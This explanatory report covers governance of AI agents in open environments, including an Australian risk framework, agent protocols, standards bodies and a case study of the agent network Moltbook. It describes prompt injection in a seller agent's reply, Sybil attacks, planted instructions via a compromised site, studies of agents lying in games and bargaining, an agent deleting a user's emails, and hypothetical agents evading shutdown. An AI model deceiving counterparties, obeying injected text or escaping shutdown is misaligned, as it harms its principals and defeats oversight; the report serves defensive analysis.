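# AI agents in open environments with no central authority: voluntary standards, population-scale failures and polycentric governance

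## AI agents that meet strangers on the open internet

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it plan a step, act through tools, observe the result and repeat until it finishes the task. This loop distinguishes it from a chatbot that answers once and stops. Companies use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers, and private users have begun to give them email accounts and shopping lists. Some agents now act on the open internet, where they meet agents that other people built for other purposes, with no common set of rules. Governing these encounters is partly an old problem, since strangers have always traded with each other. It is partly new because agents act faster than people can follow, exist in large numbers and often run on the same few commercial models.

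Australia's industry department commissioned the framework *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* from the Gradient Institute (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). The framework divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model produces the plan. The harness turns the model's output into actions, feeds the results back in, and may pause for a human's approval. The scaffold gives the model access to particular tools, such as a memory, a browser or a firm's ordering system.

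An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its counterparty is the agent, person or organisation it interacts with. Social scientists have long studied what goes wrong between principals and the human agents who act for them, such as brokers and elected officials. *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) presents AI agents as the same problem on a much larger scale.

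### One purchasing agent in three settings

Suppose a hospital group has an agent that buys surgical gloves. At first it works only with the group's other agents. A stock-keeping agent reports that gloves are running low, the purchasing agent drafts an order, and a third agent checks the budget. The group chose all three, wrote their instructions, keeps their logs and can switch any of them off. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance, meaning that one organisation governs every agent in the system. Things still go wrong. In one of their examples, an office chatbot passes on a contractor's travel request as plain text, the booking agent fills in the missing details with its usual assumptions, and the contractor gets a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. But the company can find the mistake in its own records and prevent a repeat by using a form that requires a departure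 airport.

Next, the hospital group lets its agent buy on an online marketplace where sellers' agents quote prices. The operator checks participants' identities, and everyone accepts the same terms and uses the same message format. This is federated governance, in which several organisations deploy agents under a shared framework that they negotiate themselves or that a mediating party, here the marketplace, sets. The group can no longer see the whole transaction, because it cannot read the seller's instructions or logs, and it cannot reverse an order alone once its agent has committed to it. The two sides may also interpret the shared format differently, with one reading a "deadline" field as the dispatch date and the other as the delivery date. In return, the operator can expel a cheat, and the group has a procedure for disputes. Reid and colleagues compare the arrangement to a flight from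 Sydney to Singapore, which is routine despite two national regulators and two air traffic control systems because an international framework covers both.

Then a shortage empties the marketplace, and the group lets its agent search the whole web. The agent finds a seller that nobody in the group has heard of, and the seller's site replies through its own agent. No operator has checked the seller or can expel it. The only records of the exchange are the group's private log and the seller's, if it keeps one. This is an open environment, meaning public infrastructure on which agents meet counterparties with whom they share no rules or governing body. Contract law still applies, but courts work far more slowly than agents, and a plaintiff has to know whom to sue.

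Within one organisation, trust rests on knowing where an agent came from. On the marketplace, the framework mediates it. In the open, Reid and colleagues write, trust is "verified or absent". These differences affect four jobs that any deployer has to do: trace an outcome to whoever caused it (attribution), make sure each agent has a mandate from a principal (authorisation), watch closely enough to step in (oversight), and test whether the system is fit for use (evaluation). In the open, the hospital group can do all four for its own agent but none for the seller's. Evaluation suffers most obviously, because the two agents first meet at the moment of purchase and nobody can test the pairing in advance.

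### Failures that no single operator can see

Careful checks on every counterparty would still miss failures that arise when many agents act the same way at once. For example, a false report of a fire at a glove factory might appear on a page that thousands of hospitals' purchasing agents consult. Each agent orders early, which is sensible for its own hospital, but together they empty the warehouses and drive up the price. No agent has malfunctioned, and each hospital has seen only its own orders.

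This is a population-scale failure, meaning one that arises from many agents interacting and that no single operator can see or stop. Reid and colleagues list correlated decisions among the causes of such failures, and note that a common signal can produce them without any coordination between agents. The problem is worse when agents run on the same model, and mixing models may help less than hoped. In an evaluation of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which Reid and colleagues cite, two models that both got an answer wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Agents also depend on shared registries, marketplaces, protocols and tools, which Reid and colleagues call the "substrate". A fault in this shared infrastructure can affect agents that have never exchanged a message.

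No regulator covers all of these agents. In polycentric governance, which the political economist Elinor Ostrom studied in other settings, several independent authorities govern one domain and none controls all of it. Applied to agents, participants would voluntarily adopt shared standards, build the public infrastructure to support them, and let their agents deal only with peers that prove at run time that they meet those standards. A deployer that finds this protection too weak can instead restrict its agent to a narrow set of permitted actions.

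### Agents that already work in the open

OpenClaw is open-source software that turns a language model into a personal agent. It supplies the harness and scaffold, and the user connects a model and the accounts the agent will use. People call these agents "claws". Reid and colleagues describe them as broad in scope and highly autonomous, and point out that a private user can approve one alone, whereas an employee would need approval from a risk department. They mention Meta's alignment director, who watched her OpenClaw agent delete all her emails. That failure involved one agent and no strangers, but it illustrates the permissions that people grant. Large companies are entering the same market. Meta had launched its own personal agent, Muse, by 9 September 2026.

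These agents turn up as customers. According to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a business has little or no control over a consumer's agent and may struggle to tell it from a human, especially when the user has given it a password. A company that built its help desk for people, and classes it under singular governance, is dealing with outside agents as soon as a customer sends one. Reid and colleagues hold that an organisation enters the open environment by its own decision to deploy there, but their own warning about claws suggests otherwise.

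Coding agents also meet strangers through the outside tools they use. Agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can do much of a programmer's work. Claude Code, for example, reads a company's code, edits files, runs commands and connects to outside tools. Volunteers write many of these tools. In *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, a paper written mostly by Microsoft staff, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that these community services vary in quality and have inconsistent permission systems. A company whose agent uses one relies on the work of someone it may never have vetted.

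There are far fewer examples between companies. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that systems of deliberately connected agents were rare as of mid-2026 and that firms kept their customer-facing agents on tight scripts. Agents from the software company Pactum negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, but the suppliers still answer through humans. The sample is small (the acknowledgements thank ten people for their help on industry practice) and the market is changing quickly. Still, the consultations suggest that the people using agents in open environments in 2026 are mainly consumers and programmers, and that agents like the glove-buying one are not yet common.

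### What the two main protocols specify

*Agentic AI communications* (2026) uses a restaurant booking to explain why agents of different organisations need common standards. The post, on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many of the internet's basic protocols, gives one participant's personal view. In the example, a diner's agent has to work with a reservation service's agent. It must find out that the other agent exists and what it can do, decide what to pass on about the diner, and hand over the diner's credentials without giving away more than the booking needs.

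Two published protocols address parts of this. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers the link between an agent and a tool. If ten agent products use fifty tools, a common protocol replaces up to five hundred separate adapters with sixty implementations, one for each product and each tool. A tool's owner runs a server that lists what the tool offers in a standard format, the agent's software reads the list, and the model's output determines which function to call and when. Agent2Agent (A2A), which came from Google, covers the link between agents. An agent publishes an Agent Card, which describes what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent can then send it a task, follow the progress, and collect the result, hours later if necessary.

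Neither protocol establishes whether the counterparty deserves trust. Discussing MCP, Xiong and colleagues write, "Capability exposure is easy to standardize, but trust is not." A server describes what a function does and how to call it, but this description does not guarantee that the call is safe in context or that the agent's principal would allow it. MCP has a framework for authorisation, but permission to access a service does not establish that the service is honest.

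A2A has this gap because it deliberately lets agents keep their plans, tools and instructions private from each other, so competitors can cooperate without opening their systems. Xiong and colleagues observe that this secrecy also makes it harder to verify what an agent did and to assign liability afterwards, and they list validating Agent Cards at scale as an open question. Both protocols leave the checks to whoever deploys the agent, or to a further standard.

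### Who writes the standards

MCP and A2A are voluntary standards, meaning published technical specifications that no law requires anyone to follow. Much of the internet runs on such standards because software that ignores the common format cannot communicate. This gives developers a strong reason to follow the format but does little to make agents behave well, since an agent that makes false promises in correctly formatted messages may still get replies. The IETF's AI Preferences group, for example, is developing a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content, but Flanagan (2026) notes in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* that the group does not try to enforce those preferences or check whether anyone respected them.

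Of the bodies now at work, the Agentic AI Foundation has the most concrete results, since it oversees specifications that people already use. The industry set it up to keep different vendors' agents compatible. Xiong and colleagues place both protocols in the stack around it, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit home for open-source projects, hosts A2A. They see the Agentic AI Foundation's value as procedural, since it provides a neutral place to manage versions, changes and conformance tests.

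The IETF is at an earlier stage. On 23 July 2026 it held a session in Vienna on whether to form a working group for agent communication. In a non-binding show of hands, participants favoured forming a group by 154 to 51 but opposed the drafted scope by 124 to 38, according to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026). The chairs returned the question of scope to a mailing list. More important for a voluntary standard, 137 people offered to write or review drafts, and 42 said they would implement the result. One participant asked why the communities around MCP and A2A, which already work at scale, would rebuild on a new IETF layer. Another objected that the draft charter excluded the behavioural security of agents. A separate IETF group, Web Bot Auth, is working on ways for automated visitors to prove their identity to websites.

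In early 2026, work on agents at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes the standards for web pages, was still largely a search for gaps in existing standards. In March, Gandon (2026) opened a task in *Standards landscape and liaisons activities* to identify missing specifications and coordinate with the IETF, the Linux Foundation and others. *AI, web, and standards* (de Vries, 2026) lists W3C community groups on agent protocols and on autonomous agents on the web, but these groups are forums for proposals and cannot issue W3C standards.

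The US government is encouraging standards for AI agents but leaving industry to write them. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began on 17 February, offers support for open protocols, research on how agents can prove their identity, and "voluntary guidelines" to inform industry-led standards. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* cites concerns about a fragmented market and slow adoption, but does not mention failures across populations of agents. The centre in charge has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence; US agencies now use "super intelligence" to mean advanced AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the centre's duties guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology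 by foreign governments, so binding rules for agents are unlikely to come from the centre.

NIST has so far published only preparatory papers on agent identity. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. In August NIST still described the project's guidance as planned. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series, followed on 27 October. That month NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, also published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The practices cover how developers should contain and report incidents with their own agents during training and testing,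 before those agents meet strangers.

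## The Australian framework of August 2026 and the run-time check on peers

Neither MCP nor A2A establishes whether a counterparty deserves trust, so each deployer has to decide how far to rely on a stranger's agent. Chapter 6 of the framework by Reid and colleagues covers that decision. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources released the framework on 10 August 2026 as the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication.

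The chapter's premise is that a deployer cannot assume that a stranger's agent has compatible aims, that nobody has hijacked it, or even that it is an agent and not a person. Watching its behaviour helps only a little, because evidence builds up over repeated dealings and a hostile party can behave well for as long as that benefits it. Reid and colleagues therefore advise deployers to treat every counterparty as a possible adversary, however cooperative it seems at first. A deployer can stay out of open environments. If it enters them, it can either limit what its agent can do or keep the agent general and have it join polycentric governance.

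### Narrow the agent, or keep it general

Narrowing suits simple, high-volume work that needs slightly more flexibility than ordinary software offers. Reid and colleagues mention agents that help customers choose from a catalogue, as one does at the Australian hardware chain Bunnings, and agents that turn claims documents into structured data. The deployer gives such an agent few tools, so that no combination of its actions can do serious harm. The agent must also follow a written procedure and base its answers on a checked set of documents. Some testers then play a hostile counterparty, while others take the place of the agent's own model and try to break out of the restrictions.

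A narrower version of the hospital group's purchasing agent might only reorder gloves from five approved suppliers within a fixed price range. Lies from a stranger could hardly affect it, but it would be useless in a shortage, when the approved suppliers have no gloves to sell.

A general agent could search more widely. Reid and colleagues say such an agent must be able to connect to trusted infrastructure that supports the standards its deployer has adopted, discover peers that use the same standards, and verify that those peers really do. One organisation might issue credentials, another run a registry and a third keep reputation scores, with none in charge of the others. But this infrastructure can itself fail or come under attack, and the chapter describes most of what exists today as immature.

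Payment is further along. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets holders of certain Commonwealth Bank and Westpac cards authorise an agent to buy things. The merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank can all see that an agent made the purchase. Reid and colleagues list it among early deployments in open environments. However, a card network sets terms for everyone who uses it, so it looks more like the federated marketplace than a group of independent authorities.

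### A 400-dollar order, step by step

A run-time check tests a counterparty's identity, credentials or record at the moment of interaction. Banks already do something similar before lending to a company. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes how a bank looks the company up in the state registry, confirms that it is in good standing, finds out who manages it and contacts those people. The paper warns that this procedure does not transfer directly to AI agents, which would need their own public registry.

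Suppose the hospital group's agent has found its unknown glove seller and is considering a trial order for 400 dollars. The controls in this example come from Reid and colleagues, who do not arrange them into a procedure. The seller, the sequence, the dollar limits and most of the rules for refusing are invented for illustration.

The agent begins with discovery, one of the framework's three abilities, by looking the seller up in a registry. It will probably find an Agent Card there. Operators write their own cards, and *AI Identity* (2026) points out that no third party vouches for the model's origin or behaviour, so a dishonest operator can publish whatever it likes. The agent therefore learns little from the card beyond where to send its next request.

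The next step applies the framework's third ability, verification, to the agent's credential, a signed statement about the agent that others can verify by cryptography. The hospital's software checks the signature, confirms that the issuer is on the hospital's own list of acceptable issuers, and looks for the name of a company that will answer for the seller's agent. The list of issuers would be short today, since Reid and colleagues find that no widely trusted issuer of agent credentials exists. A sample credential in *AgentDID* (2026) records a score of 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a test of agents' skills, including 0.75 for using a web shop. A buyer could conclude from these scores that the agent is fairly competent at shopping tasks, but would still not know whether the gloves exist.

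The issuer may have withdrawn the credential since signing it, so the software also checks for revocation. Reid and colleagues regard this as an unsolved problem, because no central provider is in contact with everyone who might need to know. Current decentralised systems issue short-lived credentials and renew them often, which works poorly for long-running agents. In this illustration, the hospital accepts only credentials less than 24 hours old and refuses the order if the revocation check gets no response. Even so, a seller whose credential was revoked an hour ago could still pass if the issuer's records were slow to update.

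The agent then looks up what other buyers have reported. Reputation systems are a standard way to manage dealings with strangers, but Reid and colleagues name two weaknesses that no deployed system for agents had overcome by August 2026. One party can pose as many satisfied customers (a Sybil attack), and language models that summarise reports tend to give praise more weight than criticism. A seller can also earn a good record honestly and then cheat on one large order, which Reid and colleagues call "last-mile betrayal". The hospital would therefore be sensible to let a bad record block the purchase without letting a good one raise the spending limit, though this rule is also an illustration.

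The spending limit does not depend on anything the seller claims. Reid and colleagues advise deployers to write down which strangers their agents may deal with, at what stakes, after what checks and when to withdraw. They also recommend hard limits on how often an agent acts and how much it consumes in total, although they concede that the right thresholds are difficult to find. Suppose the hospital allows 500 dollars for each new seller and 1,000 dollars a day for all new sellers together. The 400-dollar order fits within both limits. If one fraudster posed as five sellers, the agent could place a 400-dollar order with each and spend 2,000 dollars without exceeding the limit for any single seller. The daily limit would stop the agent after two orders, so only 800 dollars would be at risk.

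An agent should check the limit on its authority again just before it commits. In an example from the framework's chapter on federated governance, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend 20,000 dollars on server hardware. During a negotiation that lasts several days, someone corrects the figure to 10,000 in the company's access system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the corrected limit, and the company has to go through the marketplace's dispute process, which would not exist on the open web.

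The seller's agent replies with a price and adds that, to confirm stock, the buyer should connect to another server and send a list of its current suppliers. Reid and colleagues recommend treating such replies as untrusted and removing or isolating anything that looks like an instruction. In one arrangement they describe, a separate agent with no permission to act reads the incoming text and passes on a paraphrase, so an instruction that fools it cannot directly trigger an action. The hospital's purchasing agent would receive the price and the delivery date but not the request.

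The hospital's software logs what it received and why it went ahead at each step. The framework's controls also include logging in a form that people can use for oversight. Logging won't recover the money, but an investigator can use the log to reconstruct what happened and perhaps warn other buyers.

If any check fails, the agent declines the order and alerts a purchasing officer. Reid and colleagues recommend refusing interactions that move outside trusted infrastructure, and the example extends this to every failed check. The drawback is that in a shortage, the only firm with gloves in stock may be a small one without agent credentials, and someone at the hospital would have to order by phone.

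### Six new risk factors

Reid and colleagues use "risk factor" to mean a condition that makes a failure more likely but is not itself a failure. Open environments have all the risk factors of single organisations and marketplaces, plus six more.

| Risk factor | What it means | Failures it can contribute to |
|---|---|---|
| Substrate responsiveness | Agents' own activity changes the registries, marketplaces and tools they rely on | Harmful content spreads through shared tools; a few agents gain lasting influence over shared infrastructure |
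| Persistent agent presence | Agents keep running and accumulate resources and information | A group of agents develops capabilities or goals that no member has alone |
| Counterparty opacity | Nobody can establish a stranger's incentives, capability or behaviour in advance | Misunderstandings; Sybil attacks |
| Emergent-norm formation and lock-in | Informal habits become hard to change once enough agents follow them | Collusion through shared infrastructure |
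| Infrastructure exposure | Agents can attack or capture the systems that verify them | Sybil attacks; corrupted registries |
| Absence of convening authority | No central party can set rules for the whole population | Agents without identities; copies nobody can stop; messages people cannot read |

The other five are so hard to fix because there is no convening authority. No central party has the standing to make agents carry identities, enforce a shutdown across deployments, keep agents' communication readable or set any other rule for the whole population. Controls exist only where volunteers build them, so they never cover every agent.

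Reid and colleagues connect three failures to this condition. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but people who run agents on their own machines have no comparable issuer, and an agent without a lasting identity can cheat and return under another name. An agent that became able to copy itself, obtain computing power and evade shutdown could keep running after its task ended, and nobody would be able to stop all the copies. Agents may also drift into an efficient shorthand that people cannot read. The chapter presents the uncontrolled copying and the unreadable shorthand as possibilities, and much of its evidence on how populations of agents behave comes from simulations.

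Controls on agents in open environments therefore fall into three groups: those a deployer can enforce over its own agents, those that work only among parties that volunteer, and those nobody can currently provide. In the glove purchase, the spending limit, the isolation of replies and the log work whether or not the seller cooperates. The credential, the revocation query and the reputation record help only if the seller and others have joined the same system. No one can currently give every agent an identity or halt a failure across all platforms.

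Nobody covers most population-scale failures. Even if every hospital's agent in the factory-fire example had properly vetted its seller, the combined orders would still have emptied the warehouses. A run-time check examines one counterparty at a time, and here the counterparties had done nothing wrong.

### A passed check does not prove good conduct

Even for a single purchase, meeting a standard is weak evidence of honesty. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) distinguishes an identity credential, which establishes who is acting and with what authority, from a claim that the agent performs reliably, which needs separate evidence. Reid and colleagues accept this point and tell deployers to keep treating counterparties as untrusted, even on infrastructure that the deployers rely on.

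A stricter check would examine the seller's agent directly. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposal for dealings between organisations with no common authority, requires that others be able to check which model and prompt an agent is running, because its behaviour depends on both. This would expose a seller that swapped in a different model after getting its credential. But an agent would still pass if its approved prompt included an instruction to exaggerate the seller's stock.

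Past transactions are no safer as a guide. *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated marketplace for testing agents that trade for private users, counts a transaction as complete when buyer and seller both confirm it. The platform lets a buyer's agent confirm before the goods arrive and a seller's agent promise the same item to two buyers. A reputation score that adds up completed transactions would therefore count some frauds as successes.

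The hospital group could try testing the seller first. Reid and colleagues conclude that evaluation can show that an agent is able to cheat, but not that it is unable to. One instance of cheating proves the ability. To rule it out, a tester would have to cover every situation in which the agent might cheat, against an opponent that is trying to hide the ability. Suppose the hospital group placed 300 small test orders and the seller honoured them all. If the seller treated all orders alike, its rate of cheating would be below about 1%, with 95% confidence. But the test would not detect a seller that cheats only on orders above 10,000 dollars, or one whose agent can recognise a test.

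Test results also go out of date. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes its evaluation in a market with a handful of other agents and six months later competes with dozens for scarce slots. They advise focusing on one's own deployment and testing whether it survives a capable and hostile counterparty.

### How well agents detect deception

Credentials and tests leave much about an agent unverified, so it would help if agents could tell when another agent is lying. Reid and colleagues argue that agents in open environments cannot even tell an honest misunderstanding from an attack, and cite two experiments.

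In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) ran 100 games of Werewolf, a party game about hidden roles, with language models as all eight players. Two Werewolves eliminated someone each night and hid their role by day. Four ordinary Villagers, a Seer who could inspect one player a night and a Doctor who could protect one tried to vote the Werewolves out. The Werewolves won 70 games, the Villagers won 10, and 20 had no winner. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players judged whether it was. When listeners called a statement deceptive, they were right about 72% of the time, but they caught only 48% of the deceptive statements.

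The 70% result is less solid than it appears. The framework describes the game as roughly balanced for competent human players, but Agarwal and colleagues tested no humans for comparison. Their abstract counts 7,320 statements, while their results section counts 324. Speakers marked about 69% of their own statements as deceptive, and the Villagers, who had little reason to lie, did so almost as often as the Werewolves (107 of 150 statements against 56 of 74). Many of these labels probably reflect caution, so the detection scores do not measure how well models catch lies. The win rate is better evidence, though it comes from one game and an unnamed model from 2025. Suspicion of the Werewolves rose from about 52% to 62% over the rounds, which suggests that repeated contact helps, but a hospital that buys only once from a stranger would not get this benefit.

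In the other experiment, by Kraidia and colleagues (2026), several agents tried to agree on an answer through debate. Reid and colleagues report that adding one persuasive adversarial agent lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points and moved more than 30% of the group towards a false answer. They attribute this partly to training that inclines models to cooperate.

A confident agent can mislead others even when nobody intends to deceive. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models debated what was wrong with plants in photographs. Grok-4.20-Fast was among the least accurate of the three and changed its answer in only 1.3% of cases, yet its reasoning was cited as the cause 324 times when another model, Qwen-VL, changed its verdict.

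Warning an agent about bad advice may not reliably work. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, a team-leader agent worked with an advisor that argued for wrong answers, and the leader's standard instructions told it to beware of misleading advice. Whether it rejected the wrong answer depended heavily on the wording of its instructions, the task, the number and order of agents, and even their names. This is a reason for the hospital group to put the spending limit in software, where the seller's agent cannot change it by persuasion.

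A bargaining experiment from May 2026 is closer to the glove purchase and somewhat more reassuring. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), two agents haggled over goods such as a kilogram of rice, and in some versions one side knew more than the other. In one exchange between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a seller that could have accepted 1.29 dollars offered 1.95 as a "fair price". The better-informed agents were systematically dishonest and the others were mildly credulous, but lying did not get the better-informed agents better deals. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), which reviews earlier work on marketplace agents, also finds that they repeatedly behave worse when honesty conflicts with profit. Lies about a fair price may do little damage when both sides still gain from the trade, but a lie about whether the gloves exist would cost the hospital the full 400 dollars.

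### Missing infrastructure and the limits of the framework

Reid and colleagues think that most building blocks of polycentric governance are known and that standards already specify many of them, but that shared infrastructure accepted by enough parties is missing. They want a trusted issuer of credentials, a reputation system that resists fakes, a way to stop failures that cross platforms, and a way to notice when a few agents gain outsized influence over a whole population. A marketplace operator can watch for such influence because all the trades pass through its systems. In an open environment nobody can see all the activity, and methods for piecing it together from volunteers' data are at an early stage. It is also unsettled whether every message between agents has to stay readable, or whether tools that interpret the messages would be enough.

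They argue for building these things soon, because changing the infrastructure will be expensive or impossible once large populations of agents depend on it. They do not recommend policies, and they leave lawyers and regulators to work out how existing law applies to agents' actions.

A more awkward gap is that the framework assumes an organisation governs at least one agent in every interaction, which excludes dealings between two personal agents. It includes personal agents only as customers of organisations, though consumers are among the main users of agents in open environments. Reid and colleagues also exclude failures in which a human principal breaks rules the parties have agreed. *BazaarBench* covers some of these cases by simulating 30 days of trade between private users' agents, and its list of dangers includes a user who tells an agent to exploit the other traders.

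## Moltbook, where shared instruction files steered a population of agents

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, similar to Reddit. Agents write posts, comment, vote and form communities, and people are supposed only to read. Many members are personal agents that private users run on their own machines. The Australian framework does not cover dealings between such agents, and no authority governs them as a group. Yet anyone who joined in the standard way set up their agent to regularly download an instruction file from Moltbook's server and follow it. The site's operator could therefore steer other people's agents.

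Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026, according to Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) in *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*. He has said that AI wrote all of its code. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, wrote that an owner signed up an agent by sending it one line, which asked it to read the site's skill.md file and follow the instructions. The agent then registered an account and gave its owner a link, and the owner posted a message on X to prove ownership.

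The skill file also had the agent add Moltbook to its list of recurring tasks. OpenClaw, the personal-agent software that most members used, has a scheduler called the heartbeat, which works through this list every 30 minutes by default. If four hours had passed since its last visit to Moltbook, the agent was to fetch a second file, heartbeat.md, "and follow it". On 5 February Moltbook shortened the four-hour interval to 30 minutes.

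The second file was a checklist for looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Because the agent downloaded a fresh copy each time, the site's operator could change what the agent did next without contacting the agent's owner. Willison warned on 30 January about what would happen if the site's operator turned on its users or someone broke into the site. Gen Agent Trust Hub (2026), a security auditing service, raised the same problem on 17 February. It found that agents overwrote their local instructions with new versions from Moltbook that no user had reviewed.

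### A break-in and a sale

On 31 January researchers at the security firm Wiz found a key in Moltbook's public code that gave access to its whole database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the exposed data included access tokens for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and private messages, some of which contained keys to other services. The researchers could also edit any post, and they changed one to prove it. An attacker could have used the same access to plant instructions in posts that thousands of agents were reading. Moltbook closed the last hole about three hours after Wiz first made contact. Wiz did not change the instruction files, but its test showed that the site poorly protected what its agents read.

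Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook for an undisclosed price, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*. Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, were to join Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta praised the site's "always-on directory" for agents in a statement included in The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*. Such a directory is close to a registry, so Meta may have bought the site more to help agents find each other than for their posts.

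The site kept growing under its new owner. By May it had more than 200,000 agents with verified human owners, according to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026). *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, revised in October) covers more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments by about 185,000 active agents.

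### Six changes to the instructions

In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) studied what happened when Moltbook's instruction files changed. They collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days, from late January to 9 March, and obtained 41 saved copies of the instruction files from the Wayback Machine, a public web archive. They compared each copy with the previous one and found six important changes. They then compared behaviour on the site in the seven days before and after each change, though they had only four days of data after the last one.

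| Date in 2026 | Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | Comment timing | No visible effect | |
| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Posts with at least one comment | 90.1% | 32.0% |
| 8 February | Caps on an agent's first 24 hours | Average first-day actions | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there per day | 24,055 | 4,167 |
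| 25 February | A puzzle before a post becomes visible; looser rules on following others | Posts per day | 12,176 | 31,629 |
| About 1 March | Redesigned checklist | Posts per day | 33,868 | 17,616 |

The caps introduced on 8 February limited newcomers to three posts, 20 comments and one new community, and first-day activity fell by 88%. After the cryptocurrency filter took effect, posts about cryptocurrency fell by 83%. The March checklist included the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while", and posting fell by 48%.

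The puzzle seems to have backfired. It is a sum in deliberately garbled text (in one example a lobster swims at twenty metres and slows by five), which a language model can read but a simple spam program cannot. After its introduction, posts per day rose by 160% and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the check did not reduce spam. Their figures also allow a more favourable interpretation, because most of the extra posts may never have become visible. Only 27.6% of posts in the later week had passed the check, against 60.3% the week before, so the number passing rose only from roughly 7,300 to 8,700 a day.

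### What the before-and-after comparison cannot prove

Every agent that fetched the files got the new version, so no comparable group kept the old one. The result therefore includes the effects of anything else that happened in the same week. The first four changes also came within two weeks of each other, so the seven-day windows overlap.

The number of cryptocurrency posts would probably have dropped even without the filter, because they had surged the week before. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that on 9 February agents published 356,389 posts for a scheme that created digital tokens through short strings of code, making up 96% of the day's posts. Cryptocurrency's share of posts in the main community fell much less than the number did, from 40.5% to 35.7%, because other posting declined too.

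It is harder to believe that the caps alone caused the 88% drop. First-day posts barely changed, from 3.8 to 3.6 per agent, and that average is still above the cap of three. If the other actions were comments, newcomers went from about 29 comments on their first day to 0.4, and a cap of 20 comments cannot explain a fall that large. Different kinds of accounts were probably joining by then. The group that joined after the caps was almost three times as large as the group before, and the token scheme took off a day after the caps began, so many of the new accounts may have existed only to post token code.

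Posting also halved from an unusual peak. It had more than doubled after 25 February, and even after the redesign it was higher than before that date. Some of the fall may have been the earlier surge fading.

Some activity on the site did not follow the checklist. The most active account that was still running at the end made 58,995 posts and comments, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them, which is far too short for a program that works through a few steps every half hour. Weidener and colleagues cite an analysis by Eziz that found no reliable four-hour rhythm in the posts, although the instructions at the time called for one.

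The files probably influenced the agents, but the percentages are poor estimates of how much. A better test would give a random half of the agents the new file and leave the rest on the old one. Moltbook's operator could have run that test easily, but outside researchers could not.

### Limits, advice and checklist steps

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude from the six changes that hard limits work at once, while agents ignore soft guidance until it becomes a step in the checklist they execute in a loop. The skill file, a reference document, had long encouraged agents to upvote good posts, correct wrong ones and welcome newcomers. But until March the checklist had no step for upvoting or for checking replies to one's own posts, and agents rarely did either.

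Examples may influence agents more than advice does. In the 41 archived copies, all the sample code for posting used a community called "general". The site had 5,400 communities, but 63% of posts went to "general". The token scheme accounts for much of this, but without it the share would still have been about 23%, which is large for one community among thousands.

The distinction is flawed because "hard limit" covers two different things. A later copy of Moltbook's skill file describes limits that the server enforces by refusing requests from agents that post too often and removing cryptocurrency posts from any community that has not chosen to allow them. An agent cannot get round such a limit by ignoring the text, and the limit would work just as well on a human. The hospital's spending limit is kept in software for the same reason. The March line against posting out of habit was only text,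 so agents could still post. Zerhoudi and colleagues nevertheless group it with the hard limits, apparently because posting fell. If instructions count as hard limits because they succeed, the finding that hard limits succeed is partly circular.

Turning advice into a checklist step also had less effect than the lesson suggests. The March checklist asked agents to upvote every post or comment they enjoyed, and the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%. It also made replying to comments on their own posts the top priority, but the share of threads in which the author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. So far, agents have clearly responded only to the request to do less, though four days may have been too short for the upvoting and replying steps to take effect.

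### Why agents' warnings did not clean up the site

On most discussion sites, users hide bad material by voting it down. Moltbook had the same voting buttons, but its members rarely used them on comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.3% of comments had no upvotes, and that 6.7 million comments had received 1,084 downvotes in total. The ten accounts that the team's software classified as producing the most harmful material received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

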